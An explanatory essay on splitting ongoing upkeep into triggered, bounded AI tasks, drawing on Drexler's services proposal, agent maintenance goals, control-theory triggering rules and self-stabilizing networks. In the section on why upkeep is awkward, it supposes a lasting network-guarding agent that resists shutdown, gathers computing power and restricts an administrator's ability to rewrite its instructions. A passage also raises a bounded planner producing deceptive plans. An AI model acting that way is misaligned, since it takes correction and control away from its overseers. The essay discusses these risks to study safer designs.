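# Who keeps watch when upkeep is split into triggered, bounded AI tasks

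## What does it mean to split upkeep into triggered, bounded tasks?

Upkeep is the work of keeping something in a wanted condition, such as a roof watertight, a server online or a store of medicine cold. Unlike building or repairing, it has no natural last step. Computers have done much of the upkeep of other computers for decades, mostly through simple programs that run at set hours or react to alarms. AI systems can now take on the parts that used to need a technician, such as working out why a renewal failed or whether a strange login matters. Engineers can hand the whole job to one AI agent, meaning a system that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal, and leave it running. Or they can split the job into short tasks and have a clock or an alarm start each one whenever it is due, as companies selling scheduled agents already do.

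The choice matters for AI safety because an influential proposal for making very capable AI safe relies on tasks that end. Upkeep doesn't end, so it is a good test of the proposal.

### Goals that finish and goals that don't

Researchers who program software agents distinguish achievement goals from maintenance goals. An achievement goal is finished once the agent reaches a stated result. A maintenance goal is to keep a condition true for as long as the agent holds the goal. Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith (2022), in *Quantifying the progress of goals in intelligent agents*, explain the difference with a Mars rover. The rover may have the achievement goal of performing a particular science experiment, which it drops when the experiment is over. It should also keep enough charge in its battery to return to base from wherever it travels. This is a maintenance goal, so the rover never completes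 it during the mission.

An achievement goal requires a condition to hold at some time, perhaps before a deadline, while a maintenance goal requires it to hold for as long as the goal is in force. Harland and colleagues divide the agent's work on a maintenance goal into monitoring the condition, preventing it from failing where possible, and restoring it if it fails anyway, which is the only part that looks like an ordinary task.

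Even progress is hard to define for a maintenance goal. Most agent programs treat a goal as either complete or incomplete, and Harland and colleagues had to work out separately what "complete" could mean for maintenance goals. These goals can also conflict with achievement goals. If an experiment would run a rover's battery too low, they argue, the rational course is to suspend or abort the experiment. The rover can do that only if something tracks the battery during the experiment.

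### Drexler's case for bounded tasks

The case for building AI around tasks with a definite end comes mainly from Eric Drexler. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, he argues that AI could come to outperform people at practically every task without anyone building a single general agent that pursues its own goals. On this view, people want services from AI, and a service is a task that a system performs for a client. Drexler's favourite example is translation. The task ends once the system has translated the text, however much it has to know about chemistry or human motives to translate it well.

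The important feature of a service is that it has limits. Drexler (2018), in a talk also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, described services as doing something that someone wants "in bounded time with bounded resources". The AI researcher Rohin Shah (2019), in a summary of the report under the same title, wrote that a service "delivers bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time". Similarly, a "bounded task" here is a piece of work with a stated result and limits on time, resources and scope, after which the system stops. Services in this sense can still be agents. A self-driving car plans and acts in the world, and Drexler does not object to it as long as its tasks and goals are bounded.

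Drexler's case for preferring such tasks to a lasting agent starts from two theses of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that a wide range of final goals make the same intermediate goals useful, such as staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent and acquiring resources. An agent with almost any long-term project does better at it if nobody switches it off, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off, which is a common worry about advanced AI.

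Drexler accepts both theses but points to a condition in the second. Staying in existence is useful only to a system with something left to do later. A translation system has no goal beyond translating the current sentence, so guarding its own future would use up resources for no benefit. Developers who optimise the system for quality and cost will therefore tend to remove such behaviour, along with any planning that might lead to it. By the orthogonality thesis, this remains true however intelligent the system is. Drexler concludes that the incentive for self-preservation and resource-gathering is specific to goals of indefinite scope and duration.

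A task with a narrow subject can still be open-ended. Drexler recalls a remark from around 1990 by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that the goal of playing the best possible game of chess could justify turning every available resource into chess-playing machinery. The bounds therefore have to cover space, time and scope, and the measure of success should also count resource use and unintended effects against the system. Remote or late effects then add nothing to the system's score. Drexler adds that designing and optimising a system for a bounded task is itself a bounded task, which is meant to keep the development process from reintroducing open-endedness.

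*The Open Agency Model* (Drexler, 2023) repeats the contrast between agents, whose open-ended goals may motivate secret plans to gain power, and bounded tasks with limits on time and budget. One reader objected that an engineer could put the same limits on a single agent. That seems right, and it means that the protection comes from the limits, however many systems share the work. But if an agent has a one-year limit on looking after a website, the website will still need looking after when the year ends, and something will have to start the next agent.

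Wei Dai, commenting on Shah's summary, made a more damaging point. Suppose someone asks a bounded planning service for a plan to cure cancer. The service stops once it has delivered the plan, but the plan may involve deceiving anyone who might get in the way. Shah conceded that the dangerous subgoals are now "one level up", in the plan instead of the service. Shah felt that they would be easier to deal with there, because people can inspect a plan and can ask for one that interprets their request sensibly, but admitted to having no firm argument. A time limit on a system restricts what the system does later, but not the effects of its output.

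Shah expected a single integrated agent to outperform a collection of services at most tasks once someone could build one. If so, people who care mainly about results will be tempted to use the lasting agent, and the case for splitting up the work has to rest on safety, cost or ease of inspection.

### Why upkeep is the awkward case

By definition, a maintenance goal has no set end. If a capable agent has the lasting goal of keeping intruders out of a company's network, the instrumental reasoning applies almost word for word. The agent can't keep anyone out once it is off, so staying on serves the goal. More computing power would let it inspect more traffic. An administrator who can rewrite its instructions could leave the network unguarded, so limiting the administrator's access looks like a sensible precaution given its goal.

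Some upkeep goals are more worrying than others. Keeping one disk from filling up lasts as long as a larger upkeep goal but has a tiny scope, and Drexler's condition covers both scope and duration. Minsky's chess example suggests that tiny scope offers little protection if the agent is able enough and nothing charges it for resources. But a ten-line script that deletes old files every night can run for twenty years without anyone fearing that it will resist shutdown, because it isn't able to work out that shutdown would matter.

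In a passage that Drexler calls a brief sketch, the report lists monitoring the quality of services and upgrading the systems that provide them among the tasks that are "likewise bounded in scope and duration". A single check or upgrade clearly has bounds, but it is harder to see how monitoring as a whole does, since a service needs checking for as long as people rely on it. Drexler (2026), in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, compares well-organised AI to human institutions, in which operational units carry out bounded tasks with defined scopes and budgets while "monitoring surfaces problems". In this comparison, monitoring is listed separately, and the scopes and budgets belong to the operational units.

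In his 2019 report, Drexler criticises the assumption that AI systems must exist continuously, as animals do, even though engineers can start them on demand. He also holds that bounded systems can work on long-term problems. Together, these points suggest that upkeep can be a long series of short jobs, each done by a system that starts when there is work and stops afterwards.

### The parts of the split

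In its plainest form the arrangement works like this:

1. A watcher keeps evaluating a test. It is the standing part, and it may be a clock, a rule, a small model or a large one. A watcher that starts tasks at set times is a scheduler.
2. The test is the trigger condition: a date has arrived, or a reading has crossed a limit.
3. When the trigger fires, a dispatcher chooses which task to start. If there is only one possible task, the dispatcher is trivial and may be part of the watcher.
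4. A responder, the AI system that the trigger starts, does that one bounded task.
5. The responder stops, whether it has reached the stated result or run out of time or budget.

Together, these parts turn one maintenance goal into many achievement goals. "Keep C true" becomes "whenever the trigger condition holds, start a task whose result is that C is safe again". The trigger condition usually differs from the failure of C. A sensible engineer sets the trigger to fire while C still holds, with enough margin for the responder to finish before C fails. Whether the arrangement mostly prevents failures or mostly repairs them depends on that margin.

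The parts also differ in what they retain from one day to the next. Drexler stresses that engineers can separate doing a task from accumulating experience, and he sees an advantage in systems that start each problem with no memory of the last. Such a responder can't build up a long-running project of its own. But anything the next responder needs to know, such as what its predecessor tried, must be stored outside the responders.

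### Three jobs, each done both ways

The split suits some jobs better than others, and the main reason is how hard it is to tell that work is due.

The first example is a website's security certificate, a small file that lets a visitor's browser check that it has reached the genuine site. The file includes an expiry date, after which browsers warn visitors away. One lasting agent could be given the goal of keeping a valid certificate on the site. It would run all year, hold the credentials for obtaining and installing certificates, and decide when to look, when to renew and what to do if the usual supplier was unavailable. For most of the year it would have nothing to do. In the split version, a scheduler stores a date well before expiry. On that date it starts a responder, which obtains a new certificate, installs it, checks that the site is using it, and stops. The trigger requires no judgement,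 because the expiry date is in the file. But the new certificate has a new expiry date, and someone or something has to enter it in the scheduler.

A disk fills up less predictably. Programs write logs, backups and temporary files at varying rates, and they can't save their work once no space is left. Nobody can know in advance which day that will happen, but any program can check how full the disk is. A lasting agent would track usage from hour to hour, learn which programs write the most, clear or move files at its own discretion, and perhaps restrict a program that writes too much or order more storage. When the job is split up, a watcher checks disk usage at intervals and compares it with a limit. If usage is above the limit, the dispatcher picks a task: delete temporary files, compress old logs, or ask a person whether to buy a larger disk. The responder carries out that task and stops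 once usage is back below a stated level or its time runs out. Most of the intelligence goes into deciding which files are safe to delete, and the responder needs it only while it runs.

Keeping intruders out of a network is different, because noticing that there is work to do already takes judgement. An intruder with a stolen password tries to look like the employee who owns it. A login at three in the morning from another country may come from an intruder or from an employee on a business trip. A lasting agent would read the network's records continuously, learn over months what normal behaviour looks like, follow up oddities, and lock accounts or cut off machines when it became suspicious enough. In the split version, each responder gets one alert and limited access, investigates, records a finding or isolates a machine, and stops. The dispatcher decides whether each alert needs an investigation,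 immediate isolation or a person. Those parts are manageable, but the trigger condition is difficult because it amounts to "this looks wrong". A fixed rule can test for part of that, such as a hundred failed passwords in a minute. Testing for the rest may take a watcher that is about as capable as the responders it starts and has to run all the time.

### Two claims to test

The first claim is that splitting upkeep into triggered, bounded tasks moves the open-ended function from the agent to a watcher. Each responder stops, but the upkeep goes on for as long as it did before, and the watcher has to last as long as the upkeep does. If that is right, "AI only as bounded services" describes the responders but leaves out the watcher, which the whole arrangement depends on. An example of upkeep that worked with no standing part would refute the claim. The claim is narrower than the familiar worry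 that many services together might come to act as one agent, because it applies even to a single clock that triggers a single task.

The second claim is that moving the function into a simpler part makes the system safer. Drexler's argument gives some reason to believe this, because a system has to be able to plan to reason from a lasting goal to self-preservation, and a clock can't plan. Someone could therefore accept the first claim and still favour the split. But the safety gain is in doubt if the job needs a watcher that isn't simple, if a simple watcher fails in ways a capable agent would have avoided, or if the responders can change the triggers that start them.

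## Does the watching disappear, or does it move?

If splitting up the work only moves the open-ended part of upkeep, we should be able to find that part in a sufficiently explicit design. Two fields have such designs. Agent-programming researchers have specified, rule by rule, how a program pursues a maintenance goal. Control theorists have worked out when a controller has to check the system it controls and when it can leave it alone.

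### How an agent program keeps a condition true

Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents are programs built from explicit beliefs, goals and plans. Beliefs are statements the program treats as true, such as a battery's charge level. Goals are states to bring about or preserve, and plans are recipes for doing so. The program repeatedly updates its beliefs, determines how they affect its goals, and carries out the next steps of its plans.

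In 2010 Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, in *On the Life-Cycle of BDI Agent Goals*, gave a maintenance goal the form maintain(C, π, R, P, S, F), where:

- C is the condition to keep true, for instance that a robot has enough charge.
- π is a prediction mechanism, which estimates whether C is about to fail.
- R is a recovery goal, which the program adopts when it believes that C is false.
- P is a preventative goal, which the program adopts when C still holds but π predicts that it will fail.
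- S and F are success and failure conditions, and the maintenance goal lasts until one of them becomes true.

The construct requires R and P to be achievement goals, so it already splits upkeep roughly as the bounded-task proposal would, into finite repairs and whatever decides that a repair is due.

Harland, Morley and colleagues (2013), in *An operational semantics for the goal life-cycle in BDI agents*, turned this into a complete set of rules and ran them in a prototype of about 750 lines. When the program activates a maintenance goal, the goal enters a state called Monitoring, in which the program keeps checking C but runs no plan for the goal. If C fails, or π predicts that it will, a rule called "respond" makes the goal active and adopts R or P. Once that succeeds, the goal returns to Monitoring.

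The worked example follows a simplified Mars rover through one Martian day in 30 stages. The battery goal enters Monitoring at stage 2. During the third step of a four-step experiment, π predicts that the charge will drop below 10%. The program suspends the experiment, adopts a charging goal, drops it when the battery is full, and returns the battery goal to Monitoring. Later the rover interrupts the experiment again to examine an interesting rock, then drives back to base before dusk. By stage 30 the program has dropped every other goal, and the battery goal is still in Monitoring.

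In this design, the watching happens in the program's execution cycle. The repairs can't do it, since they exist only while they run. The maintenance goal doesn't quite do it either, because in the formal rules it is just a record with an identifier, some condition-action pairs and a current state. The cycle has four phases: update the beliefs and determine which goals must change state, make those changes, find plans for the active goals, and execute plans. A plan step can be executed only when no goal is due to change state, so the rover can't take one step of its experiment until the cycle has compared C with the current beliefs. The agent may decide to suspend or drop a goal, but its reasoning can't skip the response while the goal is in Monitoring, because "respond" depends only on the condition.

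The paper also mentions a way to get similar behaviour without a maintenance goal. For the interesting rocks, a programmer could use a "permanently triggered" achievement goal by changing the rule that drops the goal on success so that it instead returns the goal to waiting for its activation condition. The agent would nominally have only achievement goals, but its cycle would still test the activation condition on every round, just as it tested C, so the amount of watching would stay the same.

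The cycle compares C with the program's beliefs, though, not with the battery itself. Something else has to keep those beliefs current, and in the rover example that includes extra programming to track a clock and update beliefs such as "nearly dusk". The program also doesn't check C while the goal is pending or while the agent has suspended it. Under the 2013 rules, if a recovery goal fails, the program drops the maintenance goal too and stops checking C. In their 2022 article, Harland and colleagues have the agent retry instead. Anyone who splits upkeep into tasks faces the same choice about whether the watcher continues after a responder fails, and can easily make it by accident.

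### What finishes and what doesn't

In *Estimating the Progress of Maintenance Goals*, Thangarajah, Harland and Yorke-Smith (2015) distinguished two ways a maintenance goal can be complete. It is recovery complete when the agent has restored the condition after a violation, and permanently complete when the goal is no longer relevant and the agent no longer has to uphold the condition.

In their example, a rover must keep its battery at 30% or more until it has explored a rock and a canyon. When the charge drops too low, the goal's recovery completion is 0%, and the rover pauses to recharge, which brings it to 100%. The program estimates permanent completion separately, at 50% after the rover has explored the rock. The rover then finds four priority targets in the canyon, so the success condition grows to five parts, only one of which is done, and the estimate falls to 20%.

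A goal can become recovery complete many times but permanently complete only once. The agent isn't working towards permanent completion, because S only marks the point at which the goal no longer has a purpose.

When upkeep is split, a responder stops at recovery completion. Repeated recoveries don't add up to permanent completion. After ten recharges the rover needs its battery as much as it did before the first, and stricter time limits on each recharge wouldn't change that. The watcher stops at permanent completion, which usually depends on events elsewhere, such as a mission ending or a website closing. Sometimes there is no such point. In the 30-stage example, the battery goal's success condition is "false", so it can never be met. Where there is one, something has to check S as well as C, or a scheduler may keep renewing the certificate of a website that closed years ago.

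### Prediction in place of a margin

A BDI program checks C on every round of its loop. Good predictions might let it check less, or at least use a less cautious condition. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023) explain in *Intention Progression with Maintenance Goals* that if a rover can reliably predict how much charge its plans will use, its condition can be as loose as "the battery is above zero". If it can't, the condition has to be more conservative, say 20%, so that the rover can still reach a charger from wherever it is when the charge drops that low.

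They tested this with a simulated rover on a 20-by-20 grid with a charger in the centre. The battery held 40 units, and each move used one. The reactive versions of the rover had to keep the charge above 20, which is about what the rover needed to reach the charger from the farthest corner. The proactive versions only had to keep enough charge to reach it from wherever the rover was. All the versions visited every assigned location, up to 15 per run, and the proactive ones used less battery on average.

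The prediction works so well partly because the battery in this simulation loses charge only when the rover moves. Wu and colleagues remark that if the agent has no other goals and no condition is violated, waiting is the best way to maintain the current state. That's true on their grid, but on Mars, cold can drain a battery while the rover stands still. A prediction can replace a safety margin only for the changes its model includes.

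### Three rules for when to act next

Control theory makes this trade precise. A controller steers a changing quantity, the state x, by setting an input u. A digital controller can't adjust u at every instant, so it reads x at separate times t(0), t(1), t(2) and so on, sets u each time, and holds it until the next reading. Each update is a small bounded task. Three kinds of rule determine when the next update happens.

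In **time-triggered** control, the controller acts at a fixed period T, so t(k+1) = t(k) + T. Between actions only a clock runs, and its timing doesn't depend on whether x is on target or has gone badly wrong.

In event-triggered control, t(k+1) is the first t after t(k) at which C(x(t), x(t(k))) exceeds 0. C plays the same role as in the agent program, but here it is a number that rises above zero when the condition fails. It compares the present state, x(t), with the last state the controller used, x(t(k)). This test runs continuously between actions, so it needs a sensor that is always on.

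In self-triggered control, the next update time is t(k+1) = t(k) + M(x(t(k))). At each update, the controller uses the latest reading, x(t(k)), and a model of the system to calculate M, the time it can safely wait. A timer still has to run between updates, but the controller relies on the model instead of checking the state with a sensor.

Nowzari, Garcia and Cortés (2017), in *Event-Triggered Communication and Control of Networked Systems for Multi-Agent Consensus*, give reasons for giving up regular readings. It may make little sense to monitor an already stable system constantly in case something goes wrong, and on small battery-powered devices that share a wireless channel, every reading and message uses scarce power or bandwidth. They also cite studies from the 1960s in which faster sampling made a controller perform worse, although a fast enough rate eventually did better.

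In its basic form, the event-triggered rule reduces how often the system acts, but it still tests the condition continuously. *Periodic event-triggered control* (Heemels, Postoyan and colleagues, 2015) combines the rule with a clock. The watcher checks the trigger condition at regular intervals and closes the feedback loop only if the condition is met. Most everyday watchers work this way, including a program that reads disk usage every few minutes and usually takes no action. The BDI cycle also works this way, with one check per round.

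### An example in which a clock is enough

Let x be how far some quantity is from its target, and suppose that x' = x + u, where x' is the rate at which x changes per hour and u is the controller's input. Without input, x grows by a factor of about 2.7 every hour, because a larger deviation grows faster, like the lean of a broom balanced on a palm. The controller sets u = −2x(t(k)), which is minus twice its last reading, taken at time t(k). If it could read x continuously, x' would equal −x and the deviation would steadily shrink.

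Between updates, the controller uses an old reading, which differs from the current state by the error ε = x(t(k)) − x(t). Substituting this gives x' = −x − 2ε. The first term shrinks the deviation and the second may enlarge it, but the deviation is certain to shrink as long as the error is less than half the size of the state. The general method, described by Nowzari and colleagues, is to take a quantity that the ideal controller always reduces, work out how much of that reduction an error could undo, and trigger an update before the error can undo all of it. Here, the trigger fires when the error exceeds 0.4 times the size of the state, which leaves a safety margin.

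How long does that take? At a time s after an update, solving the equation gives

x = x(t(k)) · (2 − exp(s)) and ε = x(t(k)) · (exp(s) − 1).

The trigger fires when exp(s) − 1 = 0.4 · (2 − exp(s)), so s = ln(1.8/1.4), or about 0.25 hours (15 minutes). The reading x(t(k)) cancels out, so the interval does not depend on the size of the deviation. The deviation shrinks to five sevenths of its previous size in each interval.

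The continuous test, whose sensor is always on, therefore triggers at exactly the same times as a plain 15-minute clock. So does the self-triggered rule, because M is 15 minutes whatever the reading. Even this clock updates more often than it has to. Each update with period T multiplies the deviation by 2 − exp(T), so the deviation shrinks for any T below ln 3 hours, or about 66 minutes.

This result depends on x being a single number. *Asymptotic Behavior of Inter-Event Times in Planar Systems under Event-Triggered Control* (2022) studies systems with two state variables, using triggers that, like this one, depend on relative rather than absolute size. The interval between events in these systems depends on the proportion between the two variables (the "angle" of the state), which a one-variable system doesn't have. The angle can change from one event to the next, and the paper gives conditions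 under which the intervals settle to a constant and conditions under which they don't.

The example also assumes that nothing disturbs the system.

### A push just after an update

Suppose the controller reads x = 1 and sets u = −2. A moment later, something pushes x up to 4. The input is still −2, which suited a deviation of 1, so x' = 4 − 2 = 2 and the deviation grows.

With the continuous test, the error of 3 exceeds the limit of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, so the trigger fires at once. The controller sets u = −8 and x starts to fall. The detection delay, the time between a condition failing and the watcher detecting it, is practically zero.

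With the 15-minute clock, the push goes unseen for the whole interval, while x follows 2 + 2 · exp(s) and reaches 4.57 just before the next update. An hourly clock would also have been enough for the undisturbed system, but it lets x reach 7.44. A push of size p just after an update grows to p · exp(T) by the next one, which is 1.28 times its original size after 15 minutes and 2.72 times after an hour. A push that comes later in the interval has less time to grow.

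The trigger doesn't respond to every push, and it shouldn't. If the push had taken x only from 1 to 1.5, the error would be 0.5, below the limit of 0.6. The held input of −2 would still be strong enough to bring x down, so there would be no need to act early.

In this example, the self-triggered rule is as slow to detect the push as the clock, since both wait 15 minutes. With another trigger, it can be much slower. If the designer tolerates a fixed error of 0.1 instead of a proportional one, the predicted safe wait becomes M = ln(1 + 0.1/|x(t(k))|). That is about 6 minutes after a reading of 1, 42 minutes after a reading of 0.1, and almost two and a half hours after a reading of 0.01. The controller waits longer the closer the system is to its target, which is efficient as long as the model is right. But a push just after the reading of 0.01 would grow elevenfold before the next reading.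 If the reading is exactly zero, the formula gives an infinite wait, so no next action is due and the upkeep ends without anyone deciding to end it.

The usual remedy is to assume some disturbance in advance. *On the robustness of self-triggered sampling of nonlinear control systems*, a 2015 paper, calculates the wait as if a worst-case disturbance were acting all the time. In the example with a fixed tolerance, assuming a steady disturbance of up to 0.1 per hour changes the formula to M = ln(1 + 0.1/(|x(t(k))| + 0.1)), so the controller never waits longer than 42 minutes. Most of the extra checks find nothing. The paper calls its method conservative for this reason and suggests estimating the actual disturbance as it happens, which brings back some of the watching. In its simulations, the self-triggered method with the longest waits also had the worst control performance. If a disturbance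 exceeds the assumed worst case, the controller still won't respond until the timer runs out.

### A minimum time between events

So far the continuous test looks like the safest option if one can afford the sensor, but it can call for too many actions.

Adding a steady force that moves x towards zero at a rate of 1 per hour makes the earlier trigger, set at 0.4 of the state, fire more and more often. Starting from x = 0.01, it fires each time x has dropped to five sevenths of the last reading. The drop needed shrinks with x, so each interval is shorter than the one before. The intervals add up to a finite time, and the rule calls for infinitely many updates within 36 seconds. Control theorists call this Zeno behaviour, after the Greek philosopher whose runner has to cover an endless series of ever shorter distances.

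Designers therefore want a guaranteed minimum time between events. Some impose one, as *Digital Self Triggered Robust Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2011) does for its sampling times. Others try to prove that the system already has one. *Event-Triggered Embedded Control*, a University of Notre Dame page, reports that such a proof needs a limit on how steeply the system's rate of change can vary with its state.

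Some systems have no minimum time between triggers that holds for every starting state. *Observer-Based Event-Triggered Control of Infinite-Dimensional Linear Systems* (2026) covers systems whose state is a shape, such as that of a vibrating string, rather than a short list of numbers. In its counterexample, the first interval under an event trigger shrinks from 0.16 to 0.0015 time units as the ripples in the starting state get finer, and the paper proves that no triggering rule could avoid this dependence on the starting state. The event-triggered controller still stabilises the system in every case, while a clock with a period of 0.2 fails for all but the coarsest ripples. So a clock is enough for the one-variable example, but for some systems no clock period chosen in advance will work.

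An imposed minimum time also gives the continuous test a blind spot. If the watcher ignores its trigger for two minutes after each action, it won't respond to a push during that time. The periodic variant has the same blind spot between checks. With a check every two minutes, the push from 1 to 4 reaches 4.07 before the watcher detects it, which is a small loss compared with 4.57.

Late detection matters even without a disturbance. The proof that the deviation shrinks covers errors up to 0.5 of the state, and the trigger fires at 0.4. In the undisturbed example, the error takes about 2.2 minutes to grow from 0.4 to 0.5. Checks two minutes apart always catch it before it passes 0.5, but checks five minutes apart may not. The margin in the trigger condition allows for this detection delay, just as the simulated rover needed a reserve of charge when it couldn't predict.

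### What moves

Suppose someone wants upkeep to continue until some end point, which may never come. At every moment before then, either a responder must be running or a watcher must be running that will start the next one. No responder has to last, but a watcher has to be in place for as long as the upkeep continues, even if engineers replace the particular device many times. The job of making sure there is always a next action moves to the watcher.

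Only the triggering has to move. The responders can keep the repair knowledge, the credentials, the ability to plan, and even the job of observing the condition. Under a time-triggered or self-triggered rule, nothing checks C between actions, and the responder discovers whether anything is wrong only after it has started. These rules show that a watcher can trigger without observing, even though the agent programs combine testing and triggering in one loop.

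A watcher that observes less has to rely more on what its designers knew beforehand, and it may take longer to detect surprises. The last column shows how large the deviation gets in the worked example between the push from 1 to 4 and the controller's response.

| Rule | What runs between actions | What designers must know beforehand | Longest detection delay | Deviation reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
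| Time-triggered, every 15 minutes | A clock | How fast things can go wrong at worst | The period T | 4.57 |
| Event-triggered | A continuous test | Which measurable sign means that action is due | Practically none, or the minimum time between events | 4.00 |
| Periodic event-triggered, every 2 minutes | A clock and an occasional test | The same sign, and how far things can slip between checks | The time between checks | 4.07 |
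| Self-triggered | A timer | How the state will develop until the next action, including disturbances | The predicted wait M | 4.57 |

The delays in the table are based on the assumption that the test detects any failure present when it runs. For x, detecting a failure takes one subtraction and one comparison.

The three jobs from the previous section differ in how close they are to self-triggered. Renewing a certificate is close, because the responder that installs the new certificate can set the next start from its expiry date, which is an excellent predictor of when renewal will be due. But the organisation that issued the certificate may revoke it early, for instance after the site's secret key leaks. An early revocation is like a push just after an update, and a scheduler that holds only the expiry date could miss it for months. A second, more frequent check would shorten the delay but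 require more watching.

Periodic checks suit the disk well, as long as the limit leaves enough free space for whatever programs might write between them.

Guarding a network is the hardest kind of upkeep to fit to these rules. Intruders choose when to attack, and may take the defenders' schedule into account, so designers have no good model for calculating how long they can safely wait between tests. That is a reason for testing frequently or continuously. But the test itself takes judgement, so one that runs every second may still miss an intrusion for weeks. The detection delay then depends more on how good the test is than on which rule the designers choose, and the recent experiments on AI agents that wait and wake are relevant to test quality. Some other kinds of upkeep may need neither a test nor a clock, if the thing being maintained can trigger its own repair.

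## Can any upkeep do without a standing watcher?

Computer scientists have for half a century studied networks of computers that find and repair their own damage. These networks need no outside watcher, such as a clock or an alarm, but only because every computer in them keeps checking for damage.

### Networks that repair themselves

Dijkstra (1974), in *Self-stabilizing Systems in Spite of Distributed Control*, considered a network of simple machines that can each read only their own state and their neighbours' states. Each machine has one or more "privileges", which are yes-or-no tests on those states. When a privilege is true, the machine may make a move, which changes its own state. A privilege is thus a trigger condition, and a move is a tiny bounded task. The designer decides which states of the whole network are legitimate. Dijkstra called a network self-stabilizing if, from any starting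 state, at least one privilege is always true and the network always reaches a legitimate state after a finite number of moves.

His first solution puts the machines in a ring. In a ring of four, the machines are numbered 0 to 3, and each stores a number from 0 to 3. Machines 1, 2 and 3 each copy their left neighbour's number if it differs from their own. Machine 0, whose left neighbour is machine 3, adds one to its number if the two are equal, and goes back to 0 after 3. The ring is in a legitimate state when exactly one machine may move, that is, change its number. If every machine stores 0, only machine 0 may move. It changes to 1, the others copy the 1 in turn, and then machine 0 may move again. The right to move travels round the ring for ever, so the machines can use it to take turns using a shared resource.

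Suppose a fault leaves the ring storing 2, 0, 3, 1. Three machines may move at once. If machine 1 copies its neighbour and then machine 2 does, the ring stores 2, 2, 2, 1. Only machine 3 may then move, so the ring is legitimate again. If machine 3 moves first, then 2, then 1, the ring still needs another move, so the repair takes four moves instead of two. Dijkstra's rules repair the ring whatever order the machines move in, although no machine can read the whole ring.

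This ring never halts because taking turns never ends, but a self-stabilizing program for a finite job can't halt either. Suppose a designer adds a "finished" marker that makes a machine stop testing once all is well. The marker is a stored value, so a fault could set it while other values are wrong. The network would then stay wrong, although the definition requires it to recover from every state. Even if the marker is correct when the machine sets it, nothing will repair later damage.

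Blin, Feuilloley and Le Bouder (2019), in *Memory lower bounds for deterministic self-stabilization*, describe the usual model, in which faults can corrupt a machine's variables but not its program or identity. The guarantee therefore covers damage to the data that the machines check, but it assumes that they keep checking.

### Silent networks still read

Researchers call a self-stabilizing algorithm silent if the stored values stop changing once the network has stabilised. A silent network looks finished from outside, but Blin and colleagues note that its machines continue to exchange information even when there are no faults. Each machine keeps reading its neighbours' values, which is how a later fault gets noticed.

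Silence also requires memory. A standard example is a spanning tree, which connects every computer in a network to one root without loops. Each computer except the root stores which neighbour is its parent, and following the parents leads to the root. Suppose a fault makes B the parent of A, C the parent of B, and A the parent of C. Each still has a parent, so none can detect from that alone that the path is a loop.

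The usual remedy is for each computer to also store its distance from the root and check that it is one more than its parent's. In the loop, A's distance would have to be one more than B's, B's one more than C's, and C's one more than A's. A's distance would then have to be three more than itself, which is impossible, so at least one computer finds a mismatch. The computers also store the root's identity, because otherwise two separate trees, each with its own root, could both pass the distance check.

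Storing a distance can take 10 bits in a network of a thousand computers and 20 bits in a network of a million. Dolev, Gouda and Schneider (1999), in *Memory requirements for silent stabilization*, proved that no silent method of building a spanning tree or electing a leader can avoid this growth. The memory that neighbours read must grow at least in proportion to log n, where n is the number of computers. For a spanning tree whose links have the lowest possible total weight, the bound rises to the square of log n. The values stored in the quiet state must contain enough evidence for neighbours to catch any error, and it takes more evidence to show that a tree has the lowest total weight than to show that it is a tree.

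An algorithm that doesn't have to fall silent can store much less. The one in *Deterministic Synchronous Self-Stabilizing BFS Construction with Constant Space Complexity* (Blin, Petit and Tixeuil, 2025) needs only 6 bits per computer, however large the network. The root sends out tokens forever. Each computer passes on every second token it receives, so tokens created by a fault die out, while the root's own tokens keep arriving and expose loops. The method assumes one designated root and computers that work in lockstep. It can be very slow, since the recovery time may double with each extra link between the root and the farthest computer. At 20 links, that computer gets about one in every half a million tokens the root sends.

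So a designer can choose whether the checking uses memory or constant traffic, but with either algorithm the checking can never stop.

### Enough margin to last until the end

All of this assumes that faults can occur at any time and that the network will always matter. Some upkeep has an end date, though, and in those cases a large enough margin at the start may replace the watcher.

Suppose a research project writes 2 gigabytes of data a day for three years, or about 2,200 gigabytes in total. If the disk holds 4,000 gigabytes, nobody has to check the free space. This is self-triggered control in which the predicted wait before the first check is longer than the project. But it depends on the prediction being right. A program stuck in a loop, writing 100 megabytes a second, would fill the spare 1,800 gigabytes in five hours.

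Most jobs don't allow such a margin. A company that has to protect a network during a one-week conference still needs someone or something to watch it all week. But the end date makes the watching itself a bounded task. That fits Drexler's proposal well, provided that the date is when people stop needing the protection and not just when a contract runs out.

### Letting physics do the work

In the previous section's control example, a deviation grew by itself, like the lean of a broom balanced on a palm. A ball in a bowl, by contrast, rolls back when pushed. Similarly, if x' = −x and there is no controller, then after the push from 1 to 4, x falls to about 1.5 in an hour and 0.2 in three hours. This system has no trigger condition. The restoring force acts all the time and is stronger when the deviation is larger.

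Under a steady push, however, as in x' = −x + 2, the deviation x settles at 2 and stays there for as long as the push lasts. If the condition to maintain is that x stays below 1, that condition fails and is not restored unless something else acts. Physics of this kind limits the deviation, but the designer has to make sure that the limit is tight enough.

Engineers call a design passively safe if it stays safe without power, control signals or human action. Many lifts have a brake that springs press shut and electricity holds open, so a power cut stops the lift without anyone having to detect the cut. Somebody still has to get the lift running again, because a stopped lift is safe but not useful. Inspectors also have to check the springs, which age. But they can come every few months, whereas someone watching for power cuts would have to react within a second.

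An insulated box of ice can keep medicine cold for a day's trip without a watcher. As long as some ice is left, heat that leaks in melts ice instead of warming the medicine, so the box needs no thermostat. But a clinic that used such boxes all year would need fresh ice every day, and a scheduler to order it.

### Authority that lapses

Permissions need upkeep too, because someone has to withdraw them when they are no longer appropriate. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) defines a lease as a contract that gives its holder specified rights over property for a limited period, which makes withdrawal the default.

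Leases were designed for computers that keep local copies of files from a shared server. Such a copy is useful until someone changes the original. With a lease of, say, 10 seconds, the server won't change the file during that time without approval from the computer holding the lease. If that computer has crashed and can't reply, the server waits until the lease runs out and then makes the change, without having to find out what happened.

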